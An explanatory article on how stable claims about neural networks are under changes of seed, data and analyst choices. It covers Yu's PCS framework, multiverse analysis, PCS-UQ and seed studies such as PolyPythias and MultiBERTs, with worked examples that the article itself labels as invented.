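# Stability as a test of scientific claims about neural networks

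## What kinds of claims are made about neural networks, and what can change them?

Stability, in statistics and machine learning, is the degree to which a result stays the same when researchers change the data, the model, or a decision they made while obtaining it. Stability matters for neural networks because most of what people know about them comes from experiment. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure sets those numbers by working through examples, and researchers then test the finished network to find out what it can do. The outcome depends partly on chance and partly on choices that another team might reasonably have made differently.

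The statistician Bin Yu and her collaborators have developed a general framework for this problem, called PCS (predictability, computability and stability). In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) ask that results hold under reasonable changes at every stage of an analysis.

### What happens in a training run

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Most of the well-known claims concern language models, networks that predict how a text continues. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. In each training step, the network processes a batch of text, and the training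 program works out which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, then moves it a little in that direction. Training repeats this step many times.

Pythia, for example, is a family of openly available language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or slightly over two million tokens. A full run takes 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens. The developers saved 154 checkpoints during training, each a copy of the parameters at a given step.

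Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the common approximation $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. This counts six operations per token for each parameter. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, it gives roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Before training begins, researchers choose hyperparameters such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. They also choose a seed, a number that determines the random choices in the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If they change only the seed, training produces a different network.

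The running example will be the simple claim that training recipe A beats training recipe B. A recipe here specifies which sources go into the training text, how strictly to filter them and how aggressively to remove duplicates. AI companies routinely have to choose between recipes. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they usually do this by training small "proxy" models on each candidate before paying for a large training run. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on each recipe, and A's model answers 51 percent of a set of test questions correctly while B's answers 50 percent. The laboratory would like to conclude that A is better.

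### Three kinds of claim, often with one training run behind each point

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of such work, give the form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which in slightly altered notation is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

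$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. Researchers estimate $E$, the two constants and the two exponents from the losses of many trained models. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute grows, which contradicted an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues.

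An emergent ability is a skill that seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Such a claim might be that models below a certain size add three-digit numbers no better than chance, while models above it get most of the sums right. Wei and colleagues reported such abilities in 2022, and other researchers soon disputed their claims.

Probing results concern a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the network processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to see what it can read from them. The probe used by van der Wal and colleagues takes a weighted average of the activations across layers and turns it into probabilities for a set of labels, such as parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that used probes to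 test whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. A typical claim is that a certain layer encodes whether a word is a noun or a verb.

The evidence for such claims often comes from a single training run per configuration, mainly because of cost. The original Pythia release had one run for each model size, all on the same 300 billion tokens. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes single runs per configuration as standard in scaling-law research, and notes that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their laws to more than 400 models, each trained once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also trained each configuration once, then added two seeds for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. The main result on downstream tasks held up, but the effect on a grammar test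 ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 depending on the seed.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* reasonably defends single runs on the grounds that a scaling law gets its statistical support from regularity across many configurations, so the result doesn't depend on any one run. This seems right about chance variation when the claim is a smooth trend through hundreds of points, but it doesn't address a mistake that all the runs share, such as a badly chosen learning rate. The argument also gives little support to the laboratory with recipes A and B, or to a claim about an ability that only the largest model shows, because a single training run may be most of the evidence in those cases.

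### The seed, the data and the analyst

Recipe A's one-point lead could have come from the seed. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, with three seeds each. At the largest size, one billion parameters, the standard deviation between training runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks. If the laboratory's runs follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, and A is one point better on average, a single pair of runs will put B ahead about 36 percent of the time. Averaging three runs per recipe only lowers this to about 27 percent.

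Changing the random seed can also shift the scores of larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Two training runs scored near 76 percent, and a third, with a different seed, scored 68.7. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in the study. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points, and confirming even that one would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe.

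The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two separately on a 300-million-parameter model, with five training runs for each arrangement. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of randomness were independent and their effects added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems enough to produce most of the spread.

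The data can change in more than one way too. A recipe describes a whole population of possible text, and each training run uses one sample from it. The test questions are also a sample. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much this sampling affects results on five tasks of that period, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They redrew the training data at random 200 times, trained a model each time and tested it on the examples left out of the draw. This produced more variation than any other source they examined. The starting weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, about the same as the data order. A laboratory that varies only the seed may therefore miss the largest part of the uncertainty, although the proportions may not carry over from those small models to present-day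 ones.

The analyst's choices can also change a claim, and some of them are made before training. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a large corpus of filtered web text, with a version they had deduplicated more strictly. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each, using three seeds and two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. The original DCLM gave a better loss and a better average score on five downstream tasks at the lower learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher one.

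Their explanation uses a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The change in loss on held-out text (text kept aside for testing) is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, h$$

Here $g$ measures how well the direction that lowers the loss on the training data agrees with the direction that lowers it on the held-out text, and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose recipe A has both the larger $g$ and the larger $h$. Then A is ahead only while

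$$\eta < \frac{2\,(g_A - g_B)}{h_A - h_B}$$

and B is ahead at any higher rate. Real training takes thousands of steps, so this is an intuition and not a proof, but it does show how two sound experiments can disagree about which recipe is better without either being a fluke.

Unequal tuning causes a related problem. Many papers had reported new optimizers (the rules that decide how the parameters move at each training step) that were up to twice as fast as the usual one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting just the learning rate in a widely copied setup could make the usual optimizer up to twice as fast, so a good part of the reported advantage came from a weak baseline. They also saw the ranking of two optimizers reverse late in training, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which one appears better.

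The analyst makes other choices after training. One is the metric. Accuracy credits a model only when it gives the right answer the highest probability, while a continuous score records how much probability the right answer received, so one model could lead another on accuracy and trail it on the continuous score. The analyst also picks the layer for a probe, and the formula and fitting method for a scaling law. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how the curve was fitted. In almost any study, someone also decides which results to exclude or combine. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audited a comparison of eight language models and found two equally defensible rules for merging repeated measurements. Switching between them changed four of the eight rows in the results table and moved the headline figure by 7 percentage points.

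### Rerunning, replicating, significance and stability

Four different things can be meant by saying that a result "holds up".

The laboratory might rerun its own code with the same data and seed and get 51 and 50 percent again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this reproducibility. Reruns don't always match. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), training runs repeated with the same nominal seed, data and settings ended with losses up to 0.0029 apart. Reruns can also become impossible. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the providers had withdrawn access to four of the eight models. Even a successful reproduction establishes rather little about the recipes. If the code has a bug, the rerun has it too. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, add that fixing the seed to get the same number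 back can tie the conclusion to that seed. When they retrained eight image-recognition networks with new seeds on a simple set of handwritten digits, the ranking changed greatly from one trial to the next. The ranking was more stable on a harder set of images, a difference that only repeated training could reveal.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result recurs, and the National Academies' definition requires newly collected data. For a claim about training, this means at least new runs with new seeds, and ideally new samples of text. The terms are not used consistently. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data and model, which is close to what the National Academies call reproducibility. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*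 (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) follows the National Academies' usage more closely and reserves "robust" for a result that survives a different analysis of the same data.

A test of statistical significance checks only whether a gap this large would be surprising if a specified kind of chance were at work, so the result depends on which kind is specified. Suppose A leads B by two points on a test of 10,000 questions. The usual calculation treats the questions as a random sample and puts the standard error of the difference at about 0.7 points, so the lead is clearly significant. But this calculation takes the two trained networks as given. If accuracy varies by two points from seed to seed, the lead could easily vanish in the next pair of training runs, and adding more questions would not help.

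*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a model on training sets of different sizes, all with seed 42. Going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.0. After retraining with new seeds, the average errors for all the sizes were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

Stability is broader than replication because it includes changes that a faithful repetition would leave out. Someone who repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment at the lower learning rate with new seeds would probably find the original DCLM ahead again, and with enough training runs the lead could reach any level of statistical significance. The lead would still reverse at a learning rate that another competent team might well have chosen.

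That reversal counts against the claim "A is better training data than B", but not against "A beats B at this learning rate". Wang and colleagues respond by asking instead which recipe gives the lowest loss when each has its best hyperparameters. A reversal at some fixed learning rate doesn't refute an answer to that question, but a reversal after careful tuning of both recipes does.

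## What does the stability framework from statistics require?

The PCS framework began with work on stability alone. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, argued that a result is stable only relative to a particular aim and perturbation, where a perturbation is a deliberate, justified change to the data, the model or the analysis. She also proposed that scientific findings should, as a minimum standard, hold up under "reasonable" perturbations.

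The idea grew out of a problem in neuroscience. Yu's group worked with a laboratory that scanned people's brains while they watched film clips. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of about 2,000 tiny cubes of the visual cortex, predicting the cube's activity from thousands of image features, such as an edge at a certain place and angle. They used the lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the features' weights to zero, hoping the remaining features would indicate what that part of the brain responds to. The models predicted well, but when features are correlated, removing a small part of the data can change which ones the lasso keeps. Yu points out that the length of a scanning session is a judgement call, and the experimenters could easily have stopped ten minutes earlier. If stopping earlier would have produced a different list of features, the list is poor evidence of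 what that part of the brain responds to.

Researchers usually decide how many features to keep by cross-validation, in which they fit the model on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different parts. Lim and Yu devised a rule that also measures how much the fitted models differ. It picks the setting where they differ least, but never chooses a larger model than cross-validation would. The average model shrank from 58.8 features to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and measured activity fell only from 0.506 to 0.499, so more than half of the features had added almost nothing to prediction. This doesn't prove that the remaining features drive the brain's response, although in simulations the rule greatly reduced the false discovery rate and missed only somewhat more of the true features.

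### The three principles

Yu and Kumbier (2020), in *Veridical Data Science*, extended this idea from model fitting to the whole analysis, starting with how researchers word the question. Their PCS framework combines stability with predictability and computability.

Predictability is a check against reality. A model should accurately predict data that was not used to fit it. If it can't, there is little reason to interpret its internals, however stable they are. Yu and Kumbier distinguish between new data gathered under the same conditions and data gathered under different ones. A model fitted to data on some residents of one city might make accurate predictions about other residents of that city but not about people in another city.

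Computability concerns whether the necessary computation is feasible. For neural networks, it largely determines how much of the framework anyone can apply, because many perturbations require another training run. Yu and Kumbier ask analysts who restrict an analysis because of limited computation to document the restriction and how it might affect the conclusions.

A result is stable if it stays acceptably consistent under appropriate perturbations. Ordinary sampling error is a special case, in which the perturbation is a new sample from the same population. Yu and Kumbier also count changes in data cleaning, in the choice of algorithm and in how a scientific question is translated into a calculation. They want conclusions that another competent researcher would also reach after making slightly different decisions.

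### The target, the perturbations and the metric

A stability analysis starts from a stability target, the result whose change is being measured. Yu and Kumbier write it as

$$\mathcal{T}(D,\lambda)$$

where $D$ is the data and $\lambda$ is the model or algorithm. The target could be a prediction, a list of selected features or recipe A's lead over recipe B. The analyst then chooses a collection of datasets, $\mathbf{D}$, and a collection of models or algorithms, $\Lambda$, and computes the target for the combinations:

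$$\{\mathcal{T}(D,\lambda) : D \in \mathbf{D},\ \lambda \in \Lambda\}$$

Finally, a stability metric $s(\mathcal{T};\mathbf{D},\Lambda)$ summarises these values. If the target is a list of features, the metric might be the proportion of datasets on which the lasso selects each feature. For the two recipes, it could be the range of A's lead, or how often A is ahead.

Yu and Kumbier note that $\Lambda$ could be a set of neural network architectures, which are different ways of arranging a network's layers and connections. They also let $\Lambda$ be a set of repeated runs of an algorithm with a random component, such as stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the step-by-step training described earlier. So changing the seed is a model perturbation under the original definition. Drawing a new sample of text using the same recipe is a data perturbation.

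Nearly any result will break under some change, so a stability test depends on which perturbations are "appropriate". Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation appropriate if analysts can justify it from knowledge of the subject and of how the data were produced. A data perturbation should imitate a process that could have produced the data but didn't. A common choice is the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing cases at random from the original, so that some appear twice and others not at all. This is appropriate if the cases are roughly independent. Words within a document aren't, so it is better to bootstrap a training corpus by drawing whole documents.

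Analysts also have to judge which changes to a model are appropriate. Wang and colleagues found that their datasets swapped ranks between two learning rates. Both rates were typical in practice, so the change between them is appropriate. Analysts would learn nothing about the data from a rate so high that training collapses. Yu and Kumbier accept that such choices are subjective, and ask analysts to publish their reasons for each one so that others can dispute them.

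### PCS inference on an invented example

Yu and Kumbier turn these definitions into a four-step procedure called PCS inference. The example below uses invented numbers to apply it to recipes A and B.

To **formulate the problem**, the analyst translates the question into something computable, then specifies and justifies the target, the perturbations, the measure of predictive error and the stability metric. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether recipe A or recipe B produces the better language model at a given size. Its target is A's score minus B's on a multiple-choice test, in percentage points. It draws two separate samples of text under each recipe and trains on each sample with three seeds, which takes twelve training runs.

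The laboratory also scores every network in two ways. The plain rule takes the option with the highest total probability as the network's answer. Long options tend to lose under this rule because they contain more tokens, so the adjusted rule first divides the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. Three seeds, two datasets and two scoring rules give twelve differences:

| Text sample | Seed | A minus B, plain rule | A minus B, adjusted rule |
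|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | −6.2 | −5.5 |

**Screen by prediction.** The analyst discards models that predict held-out data badly and keeps

$$\Lambda^{*} = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)},\mathbf{x},y) < \tau\}$$

Here $h^{(\lambda)}$ is the fitted model, $\ell$ is its error when it predicts the outcomes $y$ from the inputs $\mathbf{x}$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Yu and Kumbier suggest setting the threshold at an accepted baseline, keeping the best few models, or keeping those nearly as accurate as the best. In the example, eleven of the twelve networks reach a loss between 3.1 and 3.3 on the same held-out text. The twelfth, A's network trained on sample 2 with seed 3, finished at 4.6 because something went wrong during training. A threshold of 3.5 removes that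 network and the bottom row of the table.

Prediction screening keeps one broken network from dominating the result, but it could also hide evidence that recipe A makes training runs more likely to fail. The laboratory would need to know that before paying for a large run, so it should report that one of A's six runs failed.

**Computing the target under every perturbation.** The ten remaining differences, in order, are −0.8, −0.4, +0.3, +0.6, +0.7, +0.9, +0.9, +1.4, +1.8 and +2.1. Yu and Kumbier let the analyst decide whether and how to combine results from different perturbations. Requiring stability under all of them is the cautious option because it produces fewer false positives than requiring it under any single one.

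The framework requires researchers to **report the spread** of their results. Yu and Kumbier suggest, among other options, giving the 10th and 90th percentiles. With the usual interpolation between neighbouring values, these are −0.4 and +1.8, and the range between them is the perturbation interval. Without screening, it would have run from −5.0 to +1.8.

The interval includes zero, so the laboratory can't yet say that A is better. The table shows that this is because A's lead depends on the rule. Under the plain rule, A leads in all five remaining comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. Under the adjusted rule, A leads in three of the five, and the average lead is only 0.2 points. When accurate models disagree, Yu and Kumbier advise interpreting only what they share, which is little here. Running more seeds would make both averages more precise, but it wouldn't settle which rule to use. For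 that, the laboratory would need a reason to prefer one, such as evidence that it better predicts how useful a model is in practice.

### How a perturbation interval differs from a confidence interval

If the laboratory had used only the plain rule and treated its five remaining differences as independent, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for A's average lead would run from about 0.4 to 2.2 points, which excludes zero. If the assumed model of chance is correct, 95 percent of intervals constructed this way in repeated experiments will contain the true value.

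A perturbation interval has no such guarantee in general. The range from −0.4 to +1.8 describes the middle of the results the laboratory chose to compute, and it doesn't mean that A's true lead has an 80 percent chance of falling there. If the laboratory added another scoring rule much like the plain one, the percentiles would probably rise. Yu and Kumbier say the interval's reliability depends on whether the perturbations cover the full range of appropriate choices.

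Training with many more seeds would narrow the confidence interval for A's average lead towards a single number, but not the perturbation interval in the example. The perturbation interval describes how much the answer varies from one reasonable pipeline to another.

The perturbation interval is a standard bootstrap confidence interval if the analyst uses a single method to estimate a parameter and perturbs the data only by the bootstrap. More generally, Yu (2025), in the lecture *Veridical Data Science Towards Trustworthy AI*, described uncertainty quantification as the special form of stability analysis in which a probability distribution defines the perturbation. A choice between two scoring rules has no natural probability distribution, so confidence intervals tend to leave such choices out.

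Yu and Kumbier tested PCS inference on six kinds of simulated data, where they knew which features mattered. PCS inference compared favourably with two established methods at finding those features while avoiding false ones. This is encouraging, but the simulations concerned linear models with few relevant features, which are very different from neural networks. Yu and Kumbier call for more testing, especially by other researchers.

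### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have proposed a similar idea. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that the same raw data can usually be turned into several different datasets, because researchers have to decide whom to exclude and how to group the answers. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run the analysis under every consistent combination and report all the results.

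Steegen and colleagues demonstrated this on a study of 275 women by Durante and colleagues, who had reported that fertility affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The p-value was 0.012, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur about 1.2 percent of the time if there were no such effect. Steegen and colleagues identified five arbitrary decisions, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. Where possible, they took the alternatives from Durante's own earlier papers, so the alternatives are hard to dismiss as unreasonable. The options gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones. Only 7 of the 120 produced a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

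A second study, with 502 women, gave more ambiguous results. For social political attitudes, the effect was significant in 49 percent of 210 combinations, and most of the split came from the decision about how to classify women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when Steegen and colleagues counted these women as single, and never when they counted them as being in a relationship. They suggest that future researchers word the answer more precisely, so that nobody has to make this choice.

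They also explain why preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, doesn't solve the problem. It prevents researchers from choosing the combination that gives the best result, but they still see the result of only one. A multiverse analysis has no threshold above which a finding counts as robust, though Steegen and colleagues suggest the average p-value as a reasonable first summary when all the options seem equally plausible.

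Yu and Kumbier developed the stability principle independently, and they say it leads naturally to a multiverse-style analysis. PCS is broader in some respects. Steegen and colleagues varied how they processed the answers from a single sample of women, although they suggest combining this with a multiverse of statistical models. Yu and Kumbier would also redraw the data and rerun algorithms that have a random component. They would exclude models that predict badly, whereas a multiverse includes any combination of processing choices that researchers judge reasonable. The invented example is a very small multiverse of two scoring rules, repeated across seeds and samples of text.

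*Multicurious*, a guide by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), helps researchers decide what belongs in the set. A pipeline, meaning one complete path through the decisions, is defensible if researchers could justify it to reviewers as the only analysis they ran. Two pipelines are equivalent if researchers can reasonably treat them as interchangeable. Both scoring rules in the example are defensible. But if the adjusted rule better measures what the laboratory cares about, the two aren't equivalent, and A's lead under the plain rule should count for less.

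Short and colleagues also warn that options which are sensible separately can clash when combined, so researchers have to judge whole pipelines. The number of pipelines grows quickly. In their illustration, four decisions with two or three options each produce 36 pipelines. A computer might run all 36 on survey data in minutes, but if the decisions concern how to train a network, they could require 36 training runs. Short and colleagues accept a sample of the plausible pipelines in place of the full set, which helps in such cases.

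### Developments since 2020

In a 2024 textbook, Yu and Barter broadened predictability into a general "reality check", so it also applies to work that makes no predictions, such as sorting patients into groups. Rewolinski and Yu adopted this wider version in their 2025 workflow paper, which sets out checks for six stages of a project, from formulating the problem to communicating the results. They recommend choosing the stability metric in advance, as people already do with accuracy.

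Rewolinski and Yu also measured how much data cleaning, a neglected stage, can affect results. Nineteen students on a Berkeley statistics course had separately cleaned the same records of over 43,000 children with head injuries, using the same instructions and advice from a doctor. Rewolinski and Yu applied a single published rule for deciding which children need a CT scan to all 19 versions. The false negative rate, which reflects serious injuries that the rule would miss, ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 percent. They then bootstrapped each student's version 100 times. The rates varied more between students than within any one student's bootstrapped data, partly because of a few outliers. A confidence interval computed from any one version would not have accounted for the variation between students. Students may make stranger choices than professionals do, so the effect may be a different size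 in professional work.

Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, used the framework to build intervals around individual predictions, such as the price of a particular house. The user picks a coverage level, say 90 percent, which means that the intervals should contain the true value for 90 percent of new cases. The method works as follows:

1. Train several candidate algorithms and keep the $k$ that predict held-out data best.
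2. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples of the data and retrain the surviving algorithms on each.
3. For each case in the data, collect the predictions of the models that didn't train on it. Let $m$ be the median of these predictions, and $q_{5}$ and $q_{95}$ their 5th and 95th percentiles.
4. Form the interval below, and choose the value of $\gamma$ at which such intervals contain 90 percent of the known outcomes. Use the same $\gamma$ for new cases, with the predictions of all the retrained models.

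$$\big[\,m - \gamma\,(m - q_{5}),\ \ m + \gamma\,(q_{95} - m)\,\big]$$

Because $\gamma$ multiplies the spread, the intervals widen most where the models disagree most. Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding a fixed amount to every interval instead of multiplying. On Miami house prices, multiplying reached 90 percent coverage for houses larger than 2,850 square feet, but adding a fixed amount did not.

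Agarwal and colleagues compared PCS-UQ with conformal prediction, a family of methods that guarantee the chosen coverage on average, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable (their order carries no information). On 17 datasets, all the methods achieved roughly 90 percent coverage. PCS-UQ's intervals were on average 10 to 20 percent shorter than those of two conformal methods, and 5 percent shorter than those of a third that also uses the bootstrap. Each conformal method was given the algorithm that did best on the test data, an advantage nobody would have in practice. But it had to use that algorithm for all 17 datasets, while PCS-UQ could choose a different one for each, so PCS-UQ's shorter intervals may be partly due to choosing better algorithms.

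They also tried image recognition, where the method produces a set of possible labels and a smaller set is more useful. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the best conformal method needed 6.5 labels on average to reach the target coverage. PCS-UQ needed 3.7, but took 350 minutes instead of 2. A faster version, which adds random noise to the weights of a single trained network, needed 4.2 labels and took 3 minutes.

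PCS-UQ covers much less than the framework does. In their main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the best algorithm ($k = 1$) because this gave the narrowest intervals in preliminary tests. The intervals therefore mostly reflect resampling of the data rather than the choice between algorithms. The method also leaves out data cleaning and other judgement calls, which are a large part of what distinguishes PCS from ordinary statistics. Its label sets are of little use for yes-or-no questions. The proof that it achieves the chosen coverage applies to a modified version that reserves separate data for choosing $\gamma$.

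Agarwal and colleagues also leave language models to future work, because someone would first have to define a prediction set and coverage for generated text. Even then, PCS-UQ would put intervals around a model's individual outputs, not around recipe A's lead over recipe B. The laboratory would still need the general four-step procedure to assess that lead.

Other researchers have begun to apply PCS to language models used as tools. *VDSAgents* (2025) describes a data-analysis system with several language-model agents, one of which applies the PCS principles to the others' work. Zheng (2026), in *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, proposes that statistics students audit such tools by repeating an analysis with reworded prompts or different splits of the data. She interprets predictability as applying to the whole distribution of a model's answers. For example, a language model repeatedly asked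 for random digits tends to produce too many 7s and too few repeats, and it could do this very consistently and still fail the reality check.

Zheng's proposal is for teaching, and she reports no measurements of her own. Both approaches keep the trained model fixed and perturb what people do with it. To find out whether a scaling law or one training recipe's lead over another is stable, researchers have to perturb the training itself or find a substitute that takes less compute.

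## How much changes when only the random seed changes?

The simplest way to perturb training is to change only the seed. Researchers first tried this at scale on fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. Dodge and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which is new for each task. The two mattered about equally, and some starting weights did well on several tasks.

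In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. They call such a training procedure underspecified, because many different networks satisfy it equally well and an arbitrary choice like the seed determines which one it produces.

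They found the same thing in language. They trained BERT from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They then tested the networks on sentences where the wording settles the answer but a network might rely on occupational stereotypes instead. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. Prediction screening would have kept all 100 networks, so a stability analysis has to measure the behaviour people care about as well as accuracy.

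*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguished claims about one trained network from claims about the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had studied the single BERT network that Google released. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more with different seeds and nearly the same settings. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Differences in the training setup may partly explain these two exceptions. The laboratory with recipes A and B needs a claim about procedures, because it will use the winning recipe to train a new, larger network.

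### Fifty Pythia training runs

Unlike BERT, Pythia models generate text and come in many sizes. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds at each size. Including the original runs, there were ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. Each seed changed the starting weights and how the same documents were split into training sequences.

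Average accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight multiple-choice tasks. On the four hardest, models of every size did about as well as guessing, so agreement between seeds on those tasks is uninformative. On the other four, only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) singled out the same two runs by comparing the probabilities that the finished networks assign to text.

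Two failures in ten runs is a lot if it reflects the true rate at that size, but ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The standard 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

The probing results also varied little between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, at checkpoints throughout training. They measured how accurately the probes recovered the labels and how compactly the activations encoded them. Both measures began to improve around step 1,000 and were close to their final values by step 10,000. Models of different sizes also followed almost the same path, with average correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.98 for compactness. Because those correlations pool all the tasks and checkpoints, much of the agreement comes from every model improving with training.

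A third measure, the angle between probes trained on successive checkpoints, fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. This indicates that a network's representation of these features stabilizes. But the measure compares checkpoints of the same network, so it doesn't establish that networks trained from different seeds encode nouns and verbs in the same directions.

To study training phases, the researchers collected statistics about the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Nearly all the runs passed through the states in order, and models of the same size mostly did so at similar training steps. The two outlier runs entered one of the states unusually early and, much later, fell back to an earlier state when their accuracy dropped sharply.

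This doesn't yet work as an early warning system, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. The time spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy between seeds at 410 million parameters, but only 3 percent at 160 million, where no run failed. With only ten runs and four free predictors, even meaningless predictors would explain 44 percent on average. The method seems able to recognise a failed run, but there is little evidence that it can rank healthy ones.

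### Stable averages and unstable answers

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of questions on which two networks choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each network picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each network with the seed-0 network of the same size. On two science tests, kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to near 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there.

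Suppose a test has four options per question and the networks use all four equally often, so that $p_e$ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.5 then means that two networks choose the same answer on 62.5 percent of the questions and different answers on the other 37.5 percent. The following invented results for 1,000 questions fit this description, if the networks choose the same wrong answer on 250 of the 375 questions that both get wrong:

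| | Second network right | Second network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First network right** | 375 | 125 |
| **First network wrong** | 125 | 375 |

Both networks score exactly 50 percent because each gets 125 questions right that the other gets wrong. These differences won't always cancel exactly. If each of those 250 questions had been equally likely to favour either network, independently of the others, the gap between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 similar questions, it would be only 0.5 points, but the networks would still disagree on 37.5 percent of the answers. A longer test therefore makes the average more stable, but not the individual answers. It could be safe to claim that models of this size score about 50 percent even if the seed determines whether they answer question 17 correctly.

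High agreement isn't always a good sign either. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that kappa is highest early in training because all the networks start by choosing the same wrong answers.

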